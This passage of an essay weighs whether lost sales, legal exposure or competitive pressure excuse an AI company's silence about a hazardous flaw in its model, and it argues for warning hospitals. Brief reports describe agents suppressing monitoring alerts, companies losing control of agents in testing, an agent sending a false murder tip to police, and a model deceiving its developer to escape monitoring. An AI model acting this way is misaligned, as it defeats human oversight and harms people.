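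This view would matter most when the danger was tiny. But customers who understood that a hazard threatened one person with a headache wouldn't take $300 million of business elsewhere, so announcing it wouldn't cause the loss in sales that might make a duty to warn seem absurd. If informed customers do leave in large numbers, their leaving is good evidence that they needed the information.

*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) offers a way to avoid the puzzle by treating the cost of complying with a moral theory as a distraction. It argues that if utilitarianism asks too much, it does so by holding us responsible for too much. On this view, the example company wouldn't need to work out which lost sales count. To excuse its silence, it would have to argue that it isn't responsible for hazards in its own model, which would be difficult.

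### Dividing the lost sales

Of the example company's $400 million in lost sales, $300 million comes from customers who leave because they now understand the risk, and $100 million from customers who overreact. A customer overreacts if she leaves even though the product is still worth its price to her after she correctly allows for the risk. Suppose a software firm pays $1 million a year for a model that is worth $1.2 million a year to it, and the hazard could cost the firm $50 million. If the chance of this is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $500,000, so the model is worth only $700,000 and the firm is right to leave. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $50,000, so the model is still worth $1.15 million, more than its price, and the firm overreacts if it leaves.

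The views treat the two amounts differently:

| View | $300 million from customers who understand the risk | $100 million from customers who overreact | Lost sales that count, per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the company would have earned by staying silent | Counts | Counts | $8 million |
| Diogenes, where no law requires disclosure | Counts | Counts | $8 million |
| Antipater and Cicero | Doesn't count | Probably counts | $2 million |
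| Heath | Doesn't count | Counts | $2 million |
| Murphy | No neutral answer | No neutral answer | None fixed |

The $100 million counts on Heath's approach because these customers would have bought the model in a market where everyone understood the risk. It counts even though the company isn't entitled to these customers either, since they may leave for any reason. Endörfer and Larue describe a grower of red apples who loses her only income, and starves, because blue apples come into fashion. They think it a serious fault in Heath's approach that it allows this, but even they don't suggest that shoppers owed her their custom. A loss can count even when nobody owed the loser anything. If rain ruins a rescuer's coat while she is saving a child, the coat is a cost of the rescue because she came by it honestly, though nobody owed her dry weather. The $100 million counts for a similar reason,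 since the company could have earned it honestly.

The company can't count any part of the $100 million in sales that a clearer warning would save, though. If explaining exactly who is at risk and how to reduce the danger would keep $40 million of these sales, only $60 million is a cost of warning. Managers will also be tempted to say that nearly every customer who leaves is overreacting. They could check this by asking whether their own purchasing department would drop a supplier that sent it the same warning.

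Leaving out the $300 million reduces the cost of the example company's warning from $2 billion to $1.7 billion, or from $40 million to $34 million for each death prevented. The rest of the loss comes mostly from legal liability and a smaller lead over rivals. The entitlement principle could reduce the cost much further only if the company also had no right to avoid some of those losses, such as compensation it already owes.

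## Whether legal exposure excuses silence

The example company would lose $2 billion by warning the hospitals, and half of that is legal exposure, meaning the chance that someone will sue, fine or prosecute it, and the money and penalties at stake. A warning can lead to legal costs in three different ways, although a company lawyer might treat the $1 billion as a single reason to keep quiet. It can help people the company has already harmed prove their claims. It can show that the company knew about the danger, which may raise the damages. Publishing it may also break a law or a contract, for instance by defaming someone.

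To put amounts on these costs, suppose that attackers have already used the flaw against several hospitals, that some patients died, and that nobody outside the company knows its model was involved. Suppose also that an engineer reported signs of the flaw a year ago and her managers ignored her. The $1 billion already allows for the claims that the company avoids by preventing further deaths, and it might consist of:

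| Source of the exposure | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Valid claims for harm already done | $600 million |
| Extra damages because the company ignored a known danger | $200 million |
| Unfounded claims and the expense of fighting them | $100 million |
| New exposure created by speaking | $100 million |

### Compensation for harm already done

The families of the patients who died may have a right to compensation even though they don't know whom to sue. If so, the company owes them the $600 million whether or not it warns anybody. Similarly, a man who scrapes a parked car at night owes its owner the price of the repair, and he can't refuse to leave a note because he would then have to pay. Under the entitlement principle, a loss excuses someone only if they had a right to keep what they lose. The company's claim to this money is even weaker than its claim to sales to uninformed customers,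 because the debt dates from the attacks and can be shown without first assuming a duty to warn.

A company that stays silent may still have to pay damages. In most American states, the time limit for suing stops running while a defendant conceals facts a claimant would need, so the company can't wait for the families' claims to expire.

Common-law countries such as the US and Britain have traditionally imposed no general duty to rescue strangers, so the lawyer may reply that criminals carried out the attacks and the company merely failed to stop them. But *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (Weinrib, 1980) points out that a defendant can make almost any harmful act look like a mere failure to help by describing only its last stage. For example, a driver who runs someone over could be described as only failing to brake. In *Newton v. Ellis*, an English case of 1855, a man dug a hole in a road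 and left it unlit, and a carriage ran into it at night. He wanted the court to consider only his failure to light the hole, which would have put him in the same position as everyone else who hadn't lit it. The court treated the digging and the failure to light as one act. Weinrib adds that duties not to injure people can be far more burdensome than the easy rescues that reformers want the law to require.

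The example company's model resembles the hole, and the warning resembles the lamp. The comparison isn't perfect, because no criminal pushed the carriage in, and a court would have to decide how much of the harm to blame on the attackers. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes strict liability for advanced AI, which would make that decision easier for claimants. Under this rule, which American courts apply to blasting with dynamite, a defendant must pay for the harm however careful he was. Porcaro concedes that courts have mostly used the rule for physical harm and not for stolen data, but patients' deaths are physical harm. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing support for strict liability.

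The cost of unfounded claims, unlike that of valid ones, does count in favor of silence. A hospital whose server failed for an unrelated reason may blame the model after reading the warning, even though the company owes it nothing. If 1,000 such claims cost $100,000 each to defeat or settle, the company loses $100 million that it was entitled to keep. But it can reduce this loss by publishing which versions of the model had the flaw and when, so that hospitals outside that range have no case.

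### Evidence that the company knew

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column, that "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They explain that product liability depends on what a company knew and could foresee. Punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation, depend on whether the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. The companies that warn most honestly therefore leave the most evidence against themselves, and VandeHei and Allen expect corporate lawyers to push for less candour.

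If an AI company is sued over a hazard, its lawyers will surely argue that it spoke often about the dangers and took pains to protect people. That defense is stronger for specific warnings than for general ones. If a chief executive says that AI may someday help hackers, a hospital can't act on the warning, but its lawyers can later use it as proof that he foresaw the attack. A notice that names the software to disconnect lets the hospital protect itself, and if the hospital ignores the notice, the company can argue that the hospital shares the blame.

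A warning reveals knowledge that the company already has, since the engineer's report has been in its files for a year. American claimants can demand such files in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side hands over relevant documents. If someone else traces an attack to the model, the company will have to produce the same report along with a record of its decision to say nothing. If the 50 deaths would occur at an even rate over 100 days, as assumed earlier, a month of silence adds 15 families who can argue that the company knew and did nothing. The extra damages result mostly from waiting, and they grow the longer the company waits.

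American evidence law also limits how claimants can use the warning. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a step after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, such as adding a warning, claimants can't cite that step to prove negligence or a product defect. They can use it for some other purposes, such as contradicting a witness, and the rule doesn't cover the engineer's report. Most states have a similar rule, though California's doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

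### California's suit against OpenAI

A recent case seems to support VandeHei and Allen. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited the company's recent publications. In one, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

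California accuses OpenAI of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. It doesn't object to OpenAI's warnings, though a decade of them helps to prove that the company understood the risk. The charge of deception depends on those promises, which OpenAI could have left out.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that California also alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public of only 27. In a suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. OpenAI replied to California that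 every major AI lab has found the same problem, and that since the break-in it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The money at stake in the California case is hard to estimate. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of the 50-odd unpublished incidents were one violation, the penalty would be less than $300,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per communication, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is suing over. A company that reassures millions of customers while hiding a hazard could therefore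 face a far larger penalty than one that publishes an embarrassing report.

### Whether fear of punishment excuses a rescuer

Punitive damages and penalties differ from compensation because nobody owes them until a court imposes them. The company might agree that it must pay the families but still deny that it has a duty to expose itself to punishment. Countries that punish people for failing to rescue strangers have faced a similar argument.

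| | What excuses a bystander from helping | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| France | Risk to the helper or to others | Five years in prison and €75,000 |
| Germany | Anything that makes helping too much to ask, especially considerable danger to the helper or a breach of other important duties | One year in prison or a fine |
| Vermont | Danger to the helper, interference with important duties to others, or the fact that others are already giving the help | $100 fine |

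The French rule appears in a government answer to a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. According to the same answer, courts may require someone both to help in person and to call for help. The Vermont rule is in Vermont Statutes Online's *Emergency medical care*. Actual penalties can be far below the maximum. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* describes a case in which a German court fined people €2,400 to €3,600 for failing to help.

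None of these laws lists financial loss as an excuse. The French and Vermont wording ("risk", "danger", "peril") most naturally means physical danger. German law is more open, because deciding what is too much to ask involves weighing all the interests at stake, which could include money. But Rath explains in *Unterlassene Hilfeleistung*, a set of teaching notes on the German offence, that people must set their own interests aside more readily the greater the danger to the victim and the closer their own connection with the emergency. His example of a close connection is a driver who has hit a cyclist.

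*Unterlassene Hilfeleistung; Behinderung von hilfeleistenden Personen, § 323c StGB* (Heinrich, 2025), a worksheet for law students, describes how German law treats fear of prosecution. On the prevailing view, anyone who causes an accident must always help, even if they were blameless and even if helping exposes them to prosecution for offences connected with it. A driver who hits a cyclist must therefore help even if he fears being charged for the collision. When the offence is unconnected to the accident, courts weigh its seriousness against the danger to the victim. If a burglar on his way home sees a stranger collapse in the street, and stopping to help would lead the police to the stolen goods, his fear of prison carries some weight because he had nothing to do with the collapse.

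There is a good moral reason for this distinction. If people could leave victims in danger to avoid punishment for having endangered them, worse conduct would give them a stronger excuse. A company that had carefully tested its model would have to warn the hospitals, while one that had ignored its engineer for a year could cite the $200 million in extra damages as an excuse for silence. The example company is less directly responsible than the driver, since attackers' actions came between its conduct and the danger to patients. But the extra damages punish its handling of the same hazard it now has to warn about, so they shouldn't count as a cost of the warning.

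Even a person with good reason to fear prosecution may have to do something. Rath says one can still expect a mere witness to report an accident anonymously if this doesn't noticeably increase the risk of prosecution. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's public accident insurers, similarly suggests making an emergency call where helping directly would be too much to ask. A company can also tell hospitals about a flaw through a government cybersecurity agency that doesn't name the source. If the hospitals can protect themselves just as well without knowing whose model the attackers use, the company can warn them without the exposure that comes from putting its name on the notice.

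### Self-incrimination and companies

The US Constitution gives people a privilege against incriminating themselves, which might seem to protect the company better than German law does. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered how far this privilege protects drivers from a California law that required anyone involved in an accident that damaged property to stop and give the owner their name and address. The state had charged Byers with passing another car illegally and with failing to stop after the collision. He argued that stopping would have helped the state convict him of the illegal passing.

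He lost five to four. Chief Justice Burger, writing for four justices, reasoned that the law applied to all drivers rather than to a group suspected of crime, that its purpose was to settle responsibility for damage, and that most accidents involve no crime. He considered giving a name and address a neutral act. Justice Harlan, who supplied the fifth vote, accepted that stopping could incriminate a driver, but thought the state's need for the information outweighed this when the law asked for so little.

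A hazard warning requires more than that, because the example company would have to describe what is wrong with its model. This is more like a driver explaining how he caused the crash. *Byers* might not justify compelling a person to give such an account. But in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court held that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, partly because it exists by permission of the state, which may inspect how it uses its powers. The European Union gives companies a little more protection. Since the *Orkem* judgment of 1989, the European Commission can require a company to hand over documents about a suspected cartel, but cannot require it to give answers that admit the offence.

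Someone could answer that a company may have a moral excuse for silence without having the legal privilege. But the usual case for the privilege depends on what compulsion does to people. In 1964 the Supreme Court described a cruel choice between accusing oneself, lying under oath and going to jail for refusing to speak. A company can't go to jail, and if Berkey and Collins are right, it has no life that confessing could make worse. The privilege is also only a right not to give the state evidence against oneself. It allows a man who has poisoned a well to refuse to testify about it, but it doesn't permit him to let his neighbours drink from the well.

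The company's managers do have the privilege against self-incrimination, and one of them may fear prison. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court decided that a company officer must hand over company records even if they incriminate him, though prosecutors may not tell the jury that he produced them. A company can handle warnings in a similar way. Someone who wasn't involved can write the notice and leave out who ignored the engineer, since the hospitals don't need to know that.

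Managers can also go to prison for keeping quiet. American law requires consumer product makers to report dangerous defects promptly to a federal agency. Two executives of Gree USA knew that the company's dehumidifiers could catch fire, and in 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted them of failing to report the defect in time. A judge later sentenced each of them to more than three years. AI companies may face similar duties. Kahn reports that in October 2026 the White House ordered frontier AI companies to disclose immediately any incidents they knew of involving "rogue AI", after Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The order may not cover flaws that human attackers exploit.

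### Exposure created by speaking

Some legal risks arise only because a company speaks. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to paid AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the case rests largely on public statements from a single day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together for safety, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement that will make their subscriptions less valuable.

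The subscribers oppose an agreement among rivals, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. The example company can warn the hospitals without any agreement. It could probably tell its rivals about the flaw too, since American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns. The legal risk would become serious if the companies also agreed to delay their next models. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work. Whichever of them is right about joint talks, the need for a waiver doesn't excuse a company for delaying a warning it can give alone.

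Contracts are a more likely source of new costs. The example company may have promised a software supplier to keep the supplier's security flaws secret, and telling hospitals how to protect themselves may break that promise. Any damages for the breach would count as a cost, because the company would owe the supplier nothing if it gave no warning. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce secrecy agreements that would endanger the public, which lowers the damages the company should expect. A company that keeps signing such agreements without an exception for serious danger is partly responsible for any damages it faces.

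A warning can also defame someone, for example if the company names a user it suspects of planning an attack and the suspicion is wrong. In the US, truth is a defence, and the law often protects honest statements to people who need them for their own safety. The company can usually avoid most of the remaining risk by describing how the attack works without identifying who might carry it out.

Under American securities law, speaking can be riskier than silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main rule against securities fraud, investors can't sue a company merely for saying nothing, but they can sue over a half-truth. A listed company that announces a flaw affecting "a few hospitals" when it knows of hundreds could face a claim that silence would have avoided, but giving the right number would avoid it too. Investors who sue after a warning often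 complain that the company had earlier told them everything was fine. If that assurance was false, any compensation is owed for an earlier wrong, much like the families' claims, and doesn't count as an excuse for silence.

So the $100 million of new exposure, less whatever careful drafting would save, and the $100 million for unfounded claims both count. The other $800 million doesn't, which leaves $200 million in legal costs, or $4 million for each death prevented. Adding the $600 million from the smaller lead and the $100 million in sales lost because customers overreact brings the cost of the warning to $900 million, or $18 million per death. If fear of punishment should count after all, the total is $1.1 billion, or $22 million per death.

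### Hospitals that disclosed their errors

These amounts are invented, and a real company would have to estimate its own. Hospitals have faced a similar problem. Their lawyers long advised doctors to say little after a medical error, and the argument for this advice was serious. Most patients injured by negligent treatment never sue, often because they don't know anyone made a mistake, so telling them could produce many more claims. In 2007 the health lawyer David Studdert and colleagues modelled the effects of disclosure and concluded that it would probably increase litigation.

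Staff at the University of Michigan Health System began to investigate errors, tell patients what had happened, apologise where the hospital was at fault, and offer compensation before anyone sued. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) used records from 1995 to 2007 to compare claims before and after the hospital fully adopted this programme in 2003. New claims fell by 36 percent, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell by 65 percent, from 2.13 to 0.75 on the same measure. The typical claim took about eleven months to resolve instead of sixteen, and total liability costs fell by 59 percent.

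The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the programme. One of the study's authors ran the programme. The hospital also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could admit fault and pay quickly more easily than a hospital that has to persuade independent doctors and several insurers.

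A later study, by Kachalia and colleagues (2018), did have a comparison group. It compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a similar programme with trends at hospitals that hadn't. The rate of new claims and the cost of legal defence improved at some of the four, other results didn't change significantly, and none of the hospitals did worse. These results are much less impressive than Michigan's 59 percent, but they still count against the prediction of a flood of claims. Another study of the same hospitals, by Michelle Mello and colleagues (2017), found that only 5 percent of the incidents that went through the programme led to a claim or lawsuit. When a patient qualified for compensation, the median payment was $75,000.

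An AI company can't assume it would get the same results. A hospital usually speaks privately to one patient, who already knows that something went wrong and may value an explanation from a doctor she trusts. A public notice about a flawed model could alert thousands of strangers at once that they have a claim, and class-action lawyers would read it too. The hospitals also offered money to patients they had harmed, so a company that warned people but fought every claim would be doing only half of what the hospitals did. Still, Michigan's lawyers had the same kind of worry as the example company's, and Michigan's costs fell. A company that says a warning will cost it $1 billion in court should be able to explain how it reached that figure.

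### Whether safe harbours would remove the excuse

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from certain legal consequences if they meet set conditions. Under Vermont's rescue law, for example, someone who gives the required help isn't liable for damages unless they were grossly negligent or expected payment. Most American states have similar protections, called Good Samaritan laws, for people who give emergency aid. But as *Medical Malpractice Litigation and the NH Good Samaritan Statute* explains, these laws are meant to encourage volunteers by removing their fear of lawsuits, and courts in several states, including Tennessee and California, have refused to apply them to people who already had a duty of care. By that reasoning, an AI company shouldn't get immunity for harm its own product has done. Immunity would also make the families bear the $600 million and give companies less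 reason to prevent flaws.

A better safe harbour would protect the warning without reducing the company's liability for the hazard itself. Congress did something like this in 1998, when companies were afraid to discuss whether their computers would fail in 2000. In most civil lawsuits, the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act stopped claimants from using a company's official statement about its readiness as proof that the statement was true, but they could still prove the same facts in other ways. The Act also gave companies a temporary antitrust exemption for sharing information about the problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave similar protection to companies that share technical signs of an attack, though it lapsed in 2025 and Congress then revived it for limited periods.

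Such laws could remove much of the $100 million in new exposure, and some of the cost of unfounded claims, from the example company's excuse. They might do less to reduce actual lawsuits. Most states now keep doctors' apologies out of court at least sometimes, but Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019) found that the laws didn't generally reduce malpractice claims, and that non-surgeons faced more lawsuits where such laws were in force. A patient who hears an apology learns that there is something to investigate and can then find other evidence. The Massachusetts hospitals worked under a broader law that protected apologies and also required patients to give about six months' notice before suing, so that the two sides had time to settle.

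The company's managers may also stay silent to avoid the other $800 million, even though it doesn't excuse their silence. A safe harbour could change that calculation by cancelling punitive damages for a company that warns people within, say, a week of learning about a hazard, while still requiring it to compensate the families in full. The week would have to start with the engineer's first report rather than when the board heard about it, or managers would have a reason not to pass such reports on.

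## Whether losing ground to rivals excuses silence

The example company can still cite $900 million as the cost of warning the hospitals, and $600 million of that comes from a smaller lead over its rivals. Suppose the company is six months ahead, and its engineers must spend two months repairing the current model instead of building the next one. Its lead shrinks to four months, so each lost month costs $300 million. If the company was going to repair the flaw quietly anyway, it would lose those two months even without the warning, so the $600 million wouldn't be a cost of the warning.

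This cost depends on what other companies do. A lawsuit costs the company the same amount whether or not its rivals are also in court, but two months of repairs cost it none of its lead if every rival stops for two months too. Rivals that hide hazards in their own models avoid such delays. Suppose they have hazards that would take them a month and a half to repair:

| What rivals do about their own hazards | Time each rival loses | Lead the company loses | Cost to the company |
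|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet and repair nothing | None | 2 months | $600 million |
| Give warnings and make repairs | 1.5 months | 0.5 months | $150 million |

The company can blame $450 million of the loss on its rivals' silence, but only if they are hiding problems with their models. If those models are sound, the company is falling behind because its product was worse, which is how competition is supposed to work.

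### Murphy's fair-share principle

Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, defends a principle that might excuse a company's silence when its rivals are silent too. His Compliance Condition holds that beneficence, the duty to promote other people's good, shouldn't demand more of someone when fewer other people are expected to comply. He concludes that each of us must do as much good as possible, but only up to the sacrifice we would have to make if everyone did their part. If $100 from every well-off person would end a famine, nobody has to give $500 when most people give nothing.

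By this reasoning, the example company is obliged to accept a $150 million loss from giving up some of its lead, but its rivals have raised the cost of warning to $600 million. Since the company can't give part of a warning for part of the cost, perhaps it needn't give one at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that several philosophers have made to Murphy. You and another person could save someone's life by paying $10 each, but the other person refuses. On Murphy's view, you have no duty to pay the full $20 yourself, which is hard to believe. Paying the extra $10 may be unfair to you, but it is much worse for the victim to die because somebody else was selfish.

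Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, explains how the extra burden can be unfair without excusing anyone. Two swimmers come across two drowning children, and each could easily save one. One swimmer does nothing, and the other just manages to save both. The idle swimmer has wronged both the child he ought to have saved and the other swimmer, who had to do his share of the work. But she was still obliged to save both children. If this is right, the example company may have a fair complaint against its rivals, but that complaint doesn't justify putting patients at risk by staying silent.

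Philosophers disagree about whether the unfairness also weakens the duty. Finley reports that Joe Horton thinks it does, and that it weakens the duty more as the extra burden grows. Anja Karnein thinks it affects only what the shirkers owe, such as compensation to those who did the shirkers' work. Horton's view helps the company more, but the unfair $450 million is less than a quarter of 1 percent of the company's value.

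Murphy's principle is also about beneficence, but a company that warns people about its own product isn't only being beneficent. If every other grocer in town uses scales that read too heavy, an honest grocer may lose money, but that doesn't entitle him to use crooked scales, even while the others do.

### Whether anyone shares the duty

Murphy's principle doesn't reduce your duty when nobody else can help. If only you can save two drowning people, your share is the whole rescue. The example company is in this position because nobody else knows about the flaw. Even if its rivals were all perfectly conscientious, they couldn't warn hospitals about it, and the company would still have to write the same notice.

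The company could still complain that its rivals are neglecting similar duties, which makes its own duty more demanding. The Compliance Condition may cover this complaint because of that added demand. But the complaint is weaker than that of the swimmer who had to save two children, because nobody is asking the company to carry out its rivals' duties.

Other hazards do have several possible rescuers. Suppose the same attack works on three companies' models and all three know it. One notice would protect the hospitals, but whoever publishes it first may lose customers to the other two, so each has a reason to wait. The fair solution is a joint notice that names all three models. If two refuse, the third is like the person with the $20 and should publish alone. It can truthfully add that the attack also works on its rivals' models, which should remove much of the disadvantage.

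### The claim that a careful company's lead is good for the world

A company might also argue that it should keep its lead for everyone else's sake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how companies build it, and that a careful company can reduce them across the industry. Rivals can adopt its published safety methods, and they copy practices that attract good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works better if the careful company is ahead.

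Amodei doesn't use this argument to defend silence, and he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But another company could use it to make a serious case for silence. A company that is six months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first. If companies lose their lead by giving warnings, and only careful companies give them, the companies that hide hazards will gradually move ahead. The next hazard may be far worse than this one, and the company that finds it may tell nobody.

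The argument about losing ground to rivals concerns outcomes, not how much the company must sacrifice. If the two lost months would put an even more careful company in front, the example company would still lose $600 million, but the argument would support warning. If a less careful rival would take the lead, it would support silence even if a donor repaid the $600 million. The argument therefore depends on a prediction that silence would save more people than it killed.

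The prediction could be right, because the stakes are so large. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that racing between AI developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If every such catastrophe killed a million people, the expected toll would be 166,000 deaths. A lead that reduced this toll by a thousandth would save 166 people, more than the 50 saved by the warning.

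But a company that hides a hazard to stay ahead is taking part in the race the experts were worried about. If its silence increased the toll by a thousandth, 166 people would die in addition to the 50. Nobody can measure effects this small or even be confident whether they raise or lower the toll, so the answer mostly reflects what the company assumed. Its estimate of the 50 deaths is much better founded, because its engineers have examined the flaw.

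There are also reasons to doubt that the lead helps. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still raise its rivals' standards to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks those practices are far from adequate. A warning might even increase a careful company's influence, since recruits who were impressed by it could tell the company's rivals.

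The company is also a poor judge of this prediction, because one answer is worth $600 million to it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Even honest managers may misjudge the evidence in their company's favor, because they know which side they are on before they read it. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When participants knew their side before reading the documents, 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards.

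Several companies may each sincerely believe they are the careful one. They can't all be right, and if they all stay silent for that reason, nobody warns of the hazard. A company that trusts its prediction could test it by showing its reasoning to outsiders who have no stake in the company and ideally understand what the hospitals stand to lose.

### Costs that companies will bear alone

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated than if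 none did.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made a similar argument on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't get left behind. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

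So OpenAI will accept some competitive disadvantage on its own, at least for a while and after something has gone wrong. It also published its models' scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it proposes as a yardstick for the limits. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but says that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

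Anthropic answered in less than two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures "in kind" and offered to work on shared measures. This suggests that rivals may soon follow a company that discloses first. It is only weak evidence about warnings, though, because a company can publish a graph of its progress without admitting that its product is dangerous.

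Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also criticised the proposed yardstick because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. His figures, reported in the Chinese news article *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), show OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scoring almost the same on the yardstick, but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make their scores look worse without weakening their models, and that the limits would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A disclosure rule could have a similar weakness. If careless companies can easily avoid reporting their hazards, the honest ones will still be the only ones to lose ground to rivals by reporting theirs.

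These arguments are about slowing down, and they don't carry over well to warnings. An article in Lawfare agrees with Anthropic that a pause by one company would achieve little, since its rivals would carry on. But if the example company warns the hospitals, the hospitals can protect themselves whatever its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar distinction. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees without waiting for anyone else, while Amodei thought that limits on the pace of progress required coordination. A warning is much more like giving evaluators access than like limiting the pace of progress.

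### Laws that make every company report

A law that made every company warn people about serious hazards would reduce the example company's competitive loss from $600 million to about $150 million. The warning would then cost $450 million in total, or $9 million for each death prevented. A similar rule already requires American car makers to notify owners about safety defects.

AI companies have some reporting duties too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most measures for managing AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents,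 and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
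| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | Deaths | 10 days | The same |

SB 53's critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

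Neither rule would help the example company much. Both mostly cover harm that has already happened, while the company has found a flaw that may cause harm later. If patients had already died, the EU code would require a report within 10 days of the company learning that its model was involved. SB 53 might not require one even then, because criminals directed the attacks and each attack may have killed only a few people. The reports also go to officials, and SB 53 exempts them from public records requests. So a company that tells hospitals about a hazard is still doing something its rivals don't have to do.

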